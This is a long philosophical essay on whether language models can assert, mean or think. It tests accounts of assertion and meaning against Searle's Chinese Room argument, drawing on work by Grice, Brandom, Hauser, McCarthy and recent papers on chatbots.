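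The intention account comes from Grice. If a woman leaves her wet umbrella where her husband will see it, she may get him to believe that it is raining, but she hasn't told him so. If she says "It's raining", she intends him to believe it because he recognises that this is what she intends. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, sets out a version of this account inspired by the philosopher P. F. Strawson. A speaker asserts that it is raining if she

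1. utters a sentence that conventionally means that it is raining,
2. with the intention
3. of causing
4. a belief in her listener
5. by means of the listener's recognition of that intention.

Henrik utters the right kind of sentence, but he can't intend the reporters to believe that a factory will close, because he doesn't know the statement is about a factory. At most he intends them to believe whatever it means, which seems too little to count as asserting on this account.

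According to the commitment account, which Robert Brandom developed, to assert something is to make oneself answerable for its truth. A speaker who asserts that the factory will close has to defend the claim or withdraw it if challenged, and she entitles others to repeat it on her authority. These two consequences are fairly definite, which helps answer critics who complain that "commitment" is no clearer than "assertion" until someone says what it involves. People can also commit themselves without knowing what they are committing to. For example, a man who signs a lease in a language he can't read may still owe the rent. So on this account Henrik, or the company through him, can assert that the factory will close.

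The commitment account doesn't necessarily favour machines. Brandom considers a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. He denies that the bird is making a claim, because it doesn't treat the sentence as a reason for saying anything else or against saying "That's green". To make a claim, a speaker has to take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Henrik does this every day in Danish, and he can refer a reporter's question to head office. A machine would also have to take part in some way, and an inner state with the right role is not enough.

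Asserting-f fits best with a third account, which Tiehen calls expressionism, on which an assertion expresses the speaker's belief. Perhaps a system can express a belief without having any idea of what a belief is. If so, a language model that thinks-f that Paris is the capital of France, and writes that sentence as a result, might be asserting it. But the model must have the belief in order to express it, so a critic of Searle who defends its assertions this way must first show that it has thoughts.

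### Whether a model's sentences mean anything

All these accounts assume that the sentence has a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model's output has any meaning, because they think literal meaning requires intentions that models lack.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example to show that the meaning of an ambiguous word depends on the speaker's intention. Sita sees something stuck in the window, thinks it is the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sports and assumes she means that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she has said something false. So her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though no listener would guess it.

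They extend the point to other words. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the pronouns could refer to either woman, and only the speaker's intention can settle which. Even a word with one meaning in each dialect needs an intention to connect it with the right dialect. For example, "boot" means part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada.

Children use words competently without thinking about conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the intentions to be implicit. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat. If a belief involving the animal concept leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to speak about the animal. In general, a speaker's intention to assert something consists in her thought explaining what she says. This is very close to the definition of asserting-f. So if a model has thoughts in the functional sense, and they explain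 what it writes, it may well have the intentions that literal meaning requires.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models lack these intentions therefore depends on what happens inside a model. They point out that a model breaks text into fragments that often don't match meaningful units. It gives "bat" the same list of numbers whichever meaning the writer had in mind. The same kind of network can process amino acids or brain scans, and nothing marks its numbers as standing for words. Training adjusts the model only to predict the next fragment.

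The claim about "bat" is true only of a language model's first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems represented "bank" in the same way whether the text was about rivers or money. Language models start with such a representation but replace it with one that depends on the surrounding words, so "bat" is represented differently in a text about caves than in one about cricket. Grindrod also cites a 2019 study that probed a model called BERT and found information about which expressions refer to the same thing. A reader needs this kind of information to work out who was wearing the glasses, though a probe can't show that the model uses it.

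The other points are not decisive either. Nerve cells process sights and sounds in much the same way, with no label to mark which is which. The experiment in which researchers swapped Texas for California inside a model suggests that a state about a place can explain what a model writes. It is fair to ask whether the state is really about Texas, but that is a question about the content of the model's states, and facts about how the model divides up text don't settle it.

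### Why the output seems meaningful

Anyone who holds that a chatbot's outputs are meaningless has to explain why people understand them and learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a sentence. Someone who finds the trail will naturally read it, but in doing so she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result *ersatz* meaning. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by writing that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and unlikely to teach them anything. Strictly speaking, a reader who took it to mean sports equipment would not be misunderstanding the answer, because on this view the answer has no meaning.

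That is hard to accept. If a child read the answer and concluded that cricket bats can fly, her teacher would say she had misunderstood it. The comparison with the ant also leaves out what most needs explaining, which is that people regularly learn from chatbots, and can do so because they read the output as English. Nobody learns much zoology from ant trails, because a trail looks like a true sentence only by luck. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that reliable signs need not have literal meaning, since tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age. But people can count tree rings without knowing any language.

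### Borrowing meaning from other speakers

Perhaps a model can borrow the meaning of its words through a chain of speakers, as people today do when they refer to Napoleon. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an argument of this kind by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, and give their own version of its example. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her only belief about Peano is false, because Gödel proved it. She has still said something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models get their words from people in the same way.

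Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name takes an intention too. Kripke, who made the idea of such chains famous, required speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they got it from. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to belong to a community of speakers, and they see no clear argument that a model can't have it.

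As Grindrod reports it, the philosopher Emma Borg distinguishes how linguistic conventions arose from what following them requires. Grice might be right that these conventions arose from what speakers intended, even if speakers don't need such intentions each time they follow one. Somebody once had to decide that bishops move diagonally in chess, but a chess program can move one correctly without deciding this again. On this view, words can keep the meaning people gave them even when a machine without intentions uses them.

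Grindrod accepts that a model trained only to predict text probably has no mental states that are about the world. He also doubts that further training could change this, because it adds relatively little to a model's abilities. But he argues that we shouldn't conclude that the model's words are meaningless, because a speaker can draw on a language that already exists. He applies two theories of how words get their meaning.

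The first is Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans says that a name's *producers* deal directly with its bearer and can add to the shared information about the bearer, while its *consumers* use the name by drawing on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we use it as fully as anyone could. Grindrod suggests that language models are only consumers, but that their varied and detailed answers show they have stored the information. This makes a model better placed than Henrik, who has no information to associate with any Hungarian word.

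The second is Ruth Millikan's theory, on which people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. The function of declarative sentences, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. Each use of a word gets its meaning from this history, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. An ant's trail has no such history. A model reproduces words because training has made it sensitive to where people used them, and where people used them depends largely on what they used them for.

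Evans himself required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, partly to explain which of several people called "John" a speaker is talking about. Grindrod drops this condition, so he needs another way to settle such cases. He mentions a proposal that how the conversation continues can settle them, and admits that words like "that" remain difficult. The example of Sita and the bat shows that a speaker's intention, when there is one, can override what everyone else would assume. This doesn't refute Grindrod, because it doesn't show that words are meaningless when there is no such intention. He suggests that intentions may be one way for words to get their meaning, and that models' words get it in another way.

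He explicitly sets aside whether models perform speech acts. So even if he is right, he has shown only that a model's sentences have a meaning, not that the model knows what they mean or asserts anything with them.

### Names that a model invents

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the idea that language models, like photocopiers, pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a gust of wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make them. Their meaning is *derivative*, because it depends on the meaning of an original that a person wrote. Borrowing meaning in this way can't easily explain names that no one has used before.

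Lederman and Mahowald argue that the new sentences a model writes can also have derivative meaning. They contrast the model with a program that picks single words at random from a large collection of texts. If the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word still has its meaning, but the sentence as a whole has none, because the words came together only by chance. A model, however, produces intelligible text because it learned from intelligible text, and it would have produced gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

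Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany sense. Suppose the training texts had come from people whose language had English grammar but very different meanings. If the statistics had been the same, the model would have been the same. This is true, but it doesn't show that the model's words mean nothing. Burge's patient would have had the same brain if he had grown up among people who used "arthritis" differently, and his words would have had a meaning in either community.

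New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald describe asking GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the model can't have copied this use from any text. In another example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. Nobody could have named those parts before the model drew them.

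Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the names could get their reference from people in some other way:

- *The people who rated the model's answers in training.* Models without this training could probably do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- *The model's creators.* One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
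- *The user who wrote the request.* A random process could have produced the same request by chance.
- *The reader.* A frog might evolve to croak something like "rain" before wet weather. English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not mean rain in English.

They conclude that the names are much easier to explain if models have their own intentions, and that interpretivists may already have reason to think models do.

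The Marion Starlight example is weaker than it looks, however. The new name could be shorthand for a description made up of borrowed words, such as "the revolutionary who wrote a pamphlet, joined the Committee and died in the Thermidorian Reaction". But Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee and died with Robespierre, so most of this description fits them too. If the model selected Robespierre before it began to write, the name refers to him because of a state inside the model. If it only put together a plausible revolutionary life, there may be no fact about whom the name refers to. Researchers could look for a representation of Robespierre, as they have looked for rhymes that a model selects before it writes a line of verse. Finding that such a representation guided the text would be good evidence for asserting-f, and better evidence than the name alone.

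Lederman and Mahowald also distinguish what a word refers to from what a speaker refers to by using it. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare refers to him, but the photocopier isn't referring to anyone or asserting anything.

### Telling someone something

Tiehen accepts that a model's sentences have their ordinary meaning and takes no stand on whether models have intentions. He argues that they still can't assert anything, because asserting requires thoughts about other minds:

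1. Language models can't learn about causes.
2. To understand minds, a system must understand causes, for instance that beliefs and desires together cause actions.
3. To perform a speech act, a speaker must have intentions about her listener's mental states.

Conclusion: language models can't perform speech acts.

For premise 1, Tiehen relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that no system can learn causes from statistics alone. According to church records from Murcia in Spain between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had offered prayers for it within the past month. This correlation could exist because the prayers brought the rain, or because droughts led people to pray and also tended to come before rain. Tiehen then imagines a chatbot that answers prayer requests for the church and writes "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentions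 a drought. He denies that it is praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand its words and act on them.

One objection is that models do well on tests of understanding other minds. GPT-4 could say where a woman would look for a computer file after a colleague had secretly moved it. In one study, it correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of thoughts about thoughts, compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that a model may pass such tests by learning how words such as "believe" and "want" are used together, without understanding the states they stand for.

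This reply depends on premise 1, which there is good reason to doubt. Pearl's limit applies to a system that has data only on which events occur together. But the texts that models learn from also contain causal claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, and reports of what happened when doctors changed a treatment. People learn most of what they know about causes from such claims and reports. Tiehen could say that a model can't understand them unless it already has some idea of causation, but then he needs an argument about what models understand, which Pearl's result about correlations doesn't provide. Tiehen notes that Pearl's view is controversial and sets out to explore what follows from it.

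Premise 3 may also be too strong. Most three-year-olds fail the test with the puppet's chocolate, yet a three-year-old who says "The dog ate my biscuit" is surely telling us something. Either she understands other minds better than the test shows, or people can assert things without such complicated intentions. Even if Tiehen is right about assertion, what he thinks models lack is different from knowledge of meaning. Someone could know what "It is raining" means and still have no idea that other people have beliefs.

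### A second sense of "assert" or a different act

"Say" clearly has a use that doesn't require a speaker who knows what the words mean. A clock says that it is ten, and a sign says that the road is closed. But this use is so weak that it doesn't even require an inner state with the right content. The sign has only derived intentionality, and Searle would agree that a computer can "say" things in the same way. "Assert" requires more, since "the sign asserts that the road is closed" sounds odd.

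Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, comes closest to giving "assert" two senses. He argues that a machine's utterances meet the requirements of different accounts of assertion to different degrees, which explains why people feel that models can assert in some sense but not in another. This pluralism about assertion differs from version A because the accounts disagree about intentions, commitments and rules more than about whether the speaker knows what her words mean. Having several theories of assertion also doesn't show that the English word has several senses. Philosophers have several theories of knowledge too, and most of them think they are disagreeing about the same thing.

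Other proposals introduce a different act. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call what a computer does when it makes an airport announcement *quasi-assertion*. If this is a new kind of act, then "assert" keeps its one sense, and the computer doesn't do what an employee does when she makes the same announcement.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) starts from the claim that chatbots can assert and that some of their current output qualifies. Williams and Bayne find strong reasons on both sides and propose that we treat chatbots as "proto-assertors". Tiehen suggests one way to distinguish the two acts, on which full assertion might require intentions about the listener's mind, while proto-assertion requires only expressing a belief. Proto-assertion would then be almost the same as asserting-f, and people would do it whenever they sincerely asserted something. It is still a different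 and less demanding act than full assertion, as walking is less demanding than marching, and the word "assert" stays unambiguous.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but *fictionally* meaningful. He doesn't propose a new sense or a new act. He says a chatbot's text leads us to imagine that someone has told us something, much as a doll leads children to imagine a baby when they play with it. Joseph Weizenbaum thought people were deluded when they confided in ELIZA, his program that imitated a therapist. His secretary, who knew it was only a program, once asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play.

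We can also learn about the real world from make-believe. If someone tells us that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot to find the town. On Mallory's view, "Siri says the film starts at eight" is literally false, but we can similarly use it to work out when to leave for the cinema. Siri asserts something only in the make-believe, but there it does so in the ordinary sense of "assert". Fictionalism therefore depends on the word having a single sense, since the pretence is that a machine does exactly what people do.

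Mallory's view explains well how people can talk to machines without believing they have minds. It is less good at explaining the difference between asking a chatbot for a story about a train and asking it when the next train leaves. We treat only the first answer as fiction, and we complain if the second is false. Mallory can say that the two answers belong to different games, one for amusement and one for learning about the world, as when people use a map. But he defends the claim that chatbot text is literally meaningless by saying that nearly every major theory of meaning implies it, and Grindrod's use of Evans and Millikan gives some reason to doubt that so many do.

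*AI Assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) asks what an AI system would need in order to assert something in the ordinary sense. The system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. The paper includes the second requirement because assertion is a social practice with norms, and a speaker who breaks them can lose people's trust or have to answer for what she said. Neither requirement mentions knowledge of meaning. If these are the only requirements, a system could assert something in the ordinary sense without knowing what its words mean, and we wouldn't need a second sense of "assert" to describe what it does.

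Present models probably do not meet both requirements. A model trained only to predict text has no clear function of describing the world, since it should continue a fairy tale as readily as a weather report. Further training for accuracy may supply that function. The requirement of sanctions is harder to meet. A user can tell a model that it is wrong, and it may apologise, but it usually carries no bad reputation into its next conversation and has nothing obvious to lose. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund that never arrives, the passenger will hold the airline responsible, not the chatbot.

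In that case the airline may have made the assertion. Butlin and Viebahn discuss *proxy* assertions, which people make through an AI system, much as the Danish company makes its announcement through Henrik. Somebody at head office knows what the Hungarian sentence means and approved it, so the company can assert that the factory will close. But the airline put the chatbot on its website without reading the chatbot's answers in advance, so it can be responsible for an assertion that nobody there has thought of.

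## Whether the split answers Searle

Searle's critics want to say that a computer can think even if it doesn't know what its symbols mean, much as a spokesman can announce a factory's closure in a language he doesn't speak and a dog can expect its dinner without having words for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two conclusions that Searle draws from the Chinese Room. The narrow one is that programming a computer cannot give it a real understanding of language, and the broader one is that human minds are not computational systems. A critic who relies on the split accepts the narrow conclusion and tries to stop Searle from going any further. To succeed, she has to do all of the following:

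- grant that neither the man nor the computer knows what the Chinese symbols mean;
- block the step from this ignorance to the claim that the computer has no mental states;
- show that its functional states are mental in more than a manner of speaking;
- set a standard that thermostats do not meet.

### The argument under each sense

Take the thought that hamburgers are food. Applied to this thought, Searle's argument runs:

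1. The computer does not know what any words mean.
2. Nothing thinks that hamburgers are food unless it knows what the words for that thought mean.

Conclusion: the computer does not think that hamburgers are food.

"Thinks" occurs in premise 2 and again in the conclusion. If version A is right, we have to decide which sense it has in each place:

| "Thinks" in premise 2 | "Thinks" in the conclusion | Is the argument valid? | Is premise 2 true? |
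|---|---|---|---|
| thinks-m | thinks-m | yes | yes, by definition |
| thinks-f | thinks-f | yes | apparently not |
| thinks-m | thinks-f | no | yes, by definition |

If "thinks" has the meaning-requiring sense throughout, the critic can accept the whole argument, because its conclusion is only that the computer doesn't think-m that hamburgers are food. If "thinks" has the functional sense throughout, premise 2 seems false, because a dog that steals hamburgers thinks-f that they are food without knowing any words for them. The argument equivocates if a reader accepts premise 2 as a matter of definition and then takes the conclusion to mean that the computer doesn't think hamburgers are food in any sense.

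If version B is right, "thinks" has one sense and the argument is valid, but the dog again shows that premise 2 is false.

Searle can repair the premise by narrowing it. The dog has smelled and eaten hamburgers, whereas the computer has received only symbols. So he could say that a system that has received only symbols has no thoughts about hamburgers unless it knows what the symbols mean. The dog is not a counterexample to this, and Maria, who learned nothing about her well from a card in Latin, seems to support it. Neither version of the split shows that the narrower premise is false. To show that, a critic must explain how a system could get content from symbols it doesn't understand.

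The word "semantics" in Searle's 1990 premises can shift in a similar way, from knowing what symbols mean to having content. If it means knowing what symbols mean, the man's ignorance supports the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, but a dog is a counterexample to the premise that all minds have semantics. If it means having content, the dog is no longer a counterexample, but the man's ignorance is only weak evidence for the premise about syntax. A critic can therefore accuse Searle of equivocating on "semantics" without claiming that "think" has two senses.

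It is not clear that Searle equivocates, though. In 1980 he wrote that a state is the belief that it is raining because of its content, and that people can express the same belief in indefinitely many ways in different languages. This suggests that he meant content all along. If so, he doesn't equivocate, but he relies on a premise that the Chinese room does little to support.

### Hauser's charge of equivocation

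In *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997), Larry Hauser, who had argued that his pocket calculator thinks, accused Searle of equivocating on a different expression, "strong AI". Searle uses it both for the claim that computers can think, or already do, and for the claim that thinking *is* running the right program. Searle also contrasts strong AI with "weak AI", which many readers take to be the view that computers only simulate thinking. A reader who believes that Searle has refuted strong AI may therefore conclude that computers only simulate thinking.

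Even if running a program is not enough for thinking, it does not follow that computers running programs do not think. Ostriches flap their wings without flying, so flapping is not enough for flight, but a sparrow that flaps may still be flying.

Searle's text gives Hauser grounds for the complaint. Searle says the right question is whether something could think "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program". But he also says that Schank's programmed computer has zero understanding, which is a claim about an actual machine. A negative answer to his question isn't enough to establish that claim.

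Hauser finds another equivocation in Searle's claim that anything that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. If "equal" means only "able to cause minds", the claim is trivial, and assuming that computers lack such powers begs the question. If it means "equal in every respect", computers do lack such powers, but the claim is false, because things with unequal powers can have the same effect. Dynamite, for example, can kill people just as an atomic bomb can, though it is far less powerful.

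Searle compared brains with engines, arguing that a diesel engine that drives a car as fast as a petrol engine must produce at least as much power. Hauser answers that an electric motor produces power too, although it has no cylinders to measure. Even if scientists discovered that brains produce thought by chemical means, computers might produce it by other means. When another critic raised the same problem, Searle said he had meant only the weak claim, which he can't use to show that computers don't think.

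Hauser also tests whether Searle's premises entail his conclusion. Let *P* stand for being a program of the right kind, *F* for being formal, *S* for having semantics and *M* for being a mind. On the simplest reading, the argument is:

1. ∀x (Px → Fx): every such program is formal.
2. ∀x (Mx → Sx): every mind has semantics.
3. ¬∀x (Fx → Sx): not everything formal has semantics.

Conclusion: ¬∀x (Px → Mx): not every such program is a mind.

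This argument is invalid. Premise 3 is true, because logic students work with formal systems that nobody has interpreted, but those systems are not programs. The same reasoning would show that some poodles have straight hair, because poodles are dogs and some dogs have straight hair.

Hauser offers Searle a better version of the argument, which says that being a program is a formal property and that no formal property guarantees semantics. This version is valid, but Hauser rejects its first premise. Nobody supposes that a program stored on a disk is thinking, so the relevant property is *running* the program, which is a process in time. A running copy has the same syntax as a stored one, so the difference between them is not formal.

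He is right about that, but the point does little to help a critic of Searle. Searle had already allowed that a running program has one causal power, "to produce the next stage of the formalism". It is hard to see how this power alone could make anything be about hamburgers. Hauser suggests adding a causal account of what the symbols refer to, and most of the explanation would have to come from that account.

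The Chinese Room could also fill the gap in the invalid version. The man runs the program and lacks semantics, so the program isn't enough. Hauser objects that this relies too heavily on how things seem to the man. He may understand Chinese unconsciously, since his answers would convince any Chinese speaker. But the man's ignorance also shows in what he can't do. If someone asks him in English what the Chinese story was about, he can't say, and if he is hungry, a Chinese sign for a restaurant won't help him. So even if the program produces thoughts, they don't seem to be his.

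Hauser can resist Searle without the split. He thinks that computers calculate and recognise commands in the ordinary senses of those words, and that we should accept this until someone gives us a good reason not to.

### Degrees, kinds and metaphors

Searle's critics had told him before 1980 that understanding comes in degrees, that it has different kinds and levels, and that whether someone understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He replied "of course, of course", but said none of this mattered because he needed only some clear cases. He said he understood stories in English, French ones less well, German ones less well still and Chinese ones not at all, while his car and his adding machine understood nothing.

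Searle's appeal to clear cases is a good answer to someone who says that the computer understands Chinese a little, as Searle understood German, but it doesn't answer the claim that mental-state words have two senses. The room is a clear case of a man who doesn't know what Chinese sentences mean. To count against the functional sense, which doesn't require knowledge of meaning, it would also have to be a clear case of a system with no thoughts about hamburgers, and the critic disputes that.

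A recent proposal about kinds of understanding raises the same issue. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, separates three dimensions of understanding, on which a system can score differently:

- *Structural*, which depends on whether relations among the system's representations match relations among things in the world.
- *Self-modelling*, which depends on whether the system has access to its own internal states and can report them because of that access.
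- *Phenomenal*, which depends on whether the system has subjective experience.

Kim expresses the structural dimension mathematically. Suppose *f* assigns a representation to each thing, *R*_W measures how closely two things are related in the world, and *R*_Z measures how closely two representations are related in the system. The system reflects the world's structure if *R*_Z(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) ≈ *R*_W(*a*, *b*) for the things it represents. For example, a model's representations of Paris and Brussels should be closer together than its representations of Paris and Tokyo. Kim cites a 2024 study that found that language models trained only on text developed internal representations of geographical coordinates.

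According to Kim, the Chinese Room scores high on experience and close to zero on the other dimensions, because Searle pictured a fixed rulebook whose symbols have no learned relations to one another. Modern systems don't fit that picture. Kim claims that Searle's example is less persuasive when applied to them, but doesn't claim that this refutes Searle.

But Searle said he could have any program we like, and a patient man could do a trained network's calculations by hand. The system's structural score would then rise, but the man would still know no Chinese. The high score for experience is misleading too, because the man's experience does not include understanding Chinese. Kim's scheme helps mainly by showing that a system can have structure that the man running it knows nothing about. Kim also concedes that a system can track something's structure without grasping it, as a thermostat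 tracks temperature without understanding heat.

Searle's other reply was that we speak metaphorically when we credit artefacts with mental states. He thought we say that a door "knows when to open" because our tools extend our own purposes, and that this proves nothing about whether doors have mental states. He was mostly arguing against people who claimed much more. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for example, wrote in 1963 that computers had exactly the same kind of cognition as humans.

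*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) gives some reasons to doubt that talk about chatbots is figurative or loose. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry with her will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators can really get angry. But someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will usually insist that it did. People who speak loosely can also add words like "roughly", as when they say dinner will be ready in roughly an hour. It would be odd to say that a chatbot "roughly answered" a question merely because it isn't a person.

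These tests suggest that people mean what they say about chatbots, but not that what they say is true. A child can sincerely say that the moon is following her and be wrong. The tests also don't support version A. Cappelen and Dever point out that if one person says "Simon answered our question", another can add "So did Claude". If "answered" has the same ordinary sense for both, a critic doesn't need a weaker one.

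### The dilemma about content

Searle's dilemma about "information processing", that computers either don't do it or do it only as stomachs do, suggests a more serious reply to the split. He could say of the functional sense:

- If thinking-f is only a matter of how we describe a system, it is what he calls as-if intentionality, and he has lost nothing.
- If a state that thinks-f has content of its own, the critic is claiming that a programmed computer can have content. She must then refute his premise about syntax, and the split doesn't help her do so.

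A critic may try to avoid the first half of the dilemma by pointing to what happens inside language models. In the experiment that swapped Texas for California, researchers could use the description "it represents Texas" to predict the effect of a change, whereas calling a lawn thirsty means only that it needs water. We could interpret a stomach as processing information about share prices, but this would not help us predict what the stomach will do next.

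Searle could reply that the researchers swapped one pattern of numbers for another and got a different string of letters. English speakers know that the new answer, "Sacramento", names the capital of California, but that doesn't show that the pattern was about California for the model. The experiment still shows that the model's states have a systematic role, as thinking-f requires, and stomachs and lawns have nothing comparable. But to explain why a state in that role is about California, the critic has to say what gives it content, so she can avoid the first half of the dilemma only by facing the second.

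Nonzero's essay against Searle, for example, defines understanding functionally, as using information-processing structures comparable to those critical to understanding in the human brain. It then attacks Searle's premise by arguing that language models have semantics. To explain how, it uses a hypothetical chart that plots animals by deadliness and speed, where a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). It compares this chart with a language model's map of words, which has thousands of dimensions.

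The example makes it look too easy for numbers to have a meaning. We know that (8, 3) concerns deadliness and speed because we labelled the axes, and the same two numbers could give the price and weight of a cake. A model with thousands of dimensions has far more structure, which rules out most other interpretations, but nobody has labelled its axes. The essay's better answer to Searle is that newer models can also identify an apple through a phone's camera, which connects the symbols with something other than symbols.

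The second half of the dilemma is therefore a real difficulty, but a critic does not have to resolve it completely. She can accept Searle's premise that syntax *by itself* is not sufficient for semantics, and say that a state gets its content partly from its causes and history. A program would then not be enough to make a machine think, but a machine running that program with the right connections to the world might still think. Searle would be right that strong AI, in his strict sense, is false, but he would not have proven that the computer has no mental states.

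The split still forces Searle to rely on arguments other than the man's ignorance. One is that a simulation isn't the real thing. He says nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, so nobody should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But a computer that simulates a clerk adding up a bill does produce the total. Searle and his critics disagree partly about whether thinking is more like rain or more like adding, so the comparison with rain doesn't settle their dispute.

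### What remains when we ban the words

Perhaps Searle and his critic agree about the facts and differ only over what to call them. David Chalmers's test for this, in *Verbal Disputes*, is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree. If they don't, the dispute was only about the word.

Suppose they disagree about whether a language model thinks that Paris is in France. We ban "think" and "mental", and put these questions to them instead:

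- *Does the model know what the word "Paris" means?* Both say no, since the critic grants this.
- *Does it have an internal state that combines with others and guides its answers about Paris?* Researchers can investigate this, and Searle could accept what they find.
- *Is that state about Paris, whatever anyone takes it to be about?* The critic says yes and Searle says no.
- *Would every machine running the same program have a state about Paris, whatever its connections with the world?* Searle says no. So does a critic who thinks that content depends partly on causes, but a defender of strong AI says yes.

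The two sides still disagree about whether the state is about Paris, so the dispute is not merely verbal. The labels "thinks-m" and "thinks-f" follow Chalmers's method of replacing a disputed word with two new ones. With these labels, we can see that the two sides agree about knowledge of meaning and disagree about content, but the labels can't resolve that disagreement.

Some related disputes are closer to being verbal. Nonzero's essay says that whether AIs understand depends largely on whether we define understanding to include the experience of understanding. Two people might agree about everything a model does, and agree that nobody knows whether it has experiences, yet give different answers because they use the word differently. Searle's 1980 paper mentions consciousness in passing, though the essay says it never does, but he rests his argument on intentionality. By 2010 he was saying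 that the Chinese room showed that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

If Searle accepted that the model's state is about Paris, and objected only to calling it "mental" because the model isn't conscious, the remaining dispute would be largely about a word. Chalmers thinks we should move beyond such disputes, although he allows that what a word should cover can be a serious practical question. For example, if a law protected anything with mental states, we would have to decide what "mental" covers.

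### The man and the program he runs

The systems reply, a much older answer to Searle, doesn't need a second sense of "understand". On this view, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does.

Searle answered that once the man has memorised everything, the system is just a part of him, so it can't understand Chinese if he doesn't. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A baby can be asleep inside a pregnant woman who is awake. Searle needs a further reason to think that if a part of the man understood Chinese, the man would too.

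John McCarthy made this point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone will agree that Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy says that Dr. Jekyll does, provided he meets certain other conditions for understanding. The two characters in Robert Louis Stevenson's story take turns with one body, whereas in Searle's example Dr. Jekyll exists because Mr. Hyde is following the instructions that specify him.

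In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), McCarthy says that the man who has memorised the rules is doing what computers do all the time when they run an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. For example, a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, which runs a game. The game can end while the imitation console keeps working. In *Themes from John Searle* (1987), McCarthy therefore recommends saying that a particular program can do something, rather than that the machine can.

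Searle had a stronger objection to the systems reply than his point about parts. He said that its supporters had no reason to believe in a second subject who understands Chinese, except that a program produced good answers. On those grounds, he thought, we would have to say that stomachs and livers understand things too. McCarthy doesn't answer this fully, because he doesn't say in his comment what the "other conditions" are. He shows that Dr. Jekyll could understand Chinese even though Mr. Hyde doesn't, but not that Dr. Jekyll does.

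McCarthy distinguishes two subjects, whereas a defender of the split distinguishes two senses. He also concedes less, since he leaves open that Dr. Jekyll knows what the Chinese words mean. But a defender of the split needs a second subject too. Suppose the memorised program has a state that plays the role of the thought that the restaurant is on fire. The program produces a warning in Chinese, and the man calmly copies it out, with no idea that anything is wrong. If anyone thinks-f that the restaurant is on fire, it isn't the man. The functional states must belong to the process he carries out or to the whole system, because if they were his, they would conflict with everything he does.

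McCarthy is less helpful on thermostats. Searle had ridiculed his remark that thermostats can have beliefs, and asked whether a hunk of metal could have strong or weak beliefs, or nervous, dogmatic or superstitious ones. He said that any theory that gives beliefs to thermostats is refuted by that fact alone. McCarthy replied that he didn't mean that all machinery has beliefs. He said we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. If we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, she will understand what will happen. McCarthy compares such simple cases with 0 and 1, which belong in the number system although we wouldn't need numbers if we only ever counted that far.

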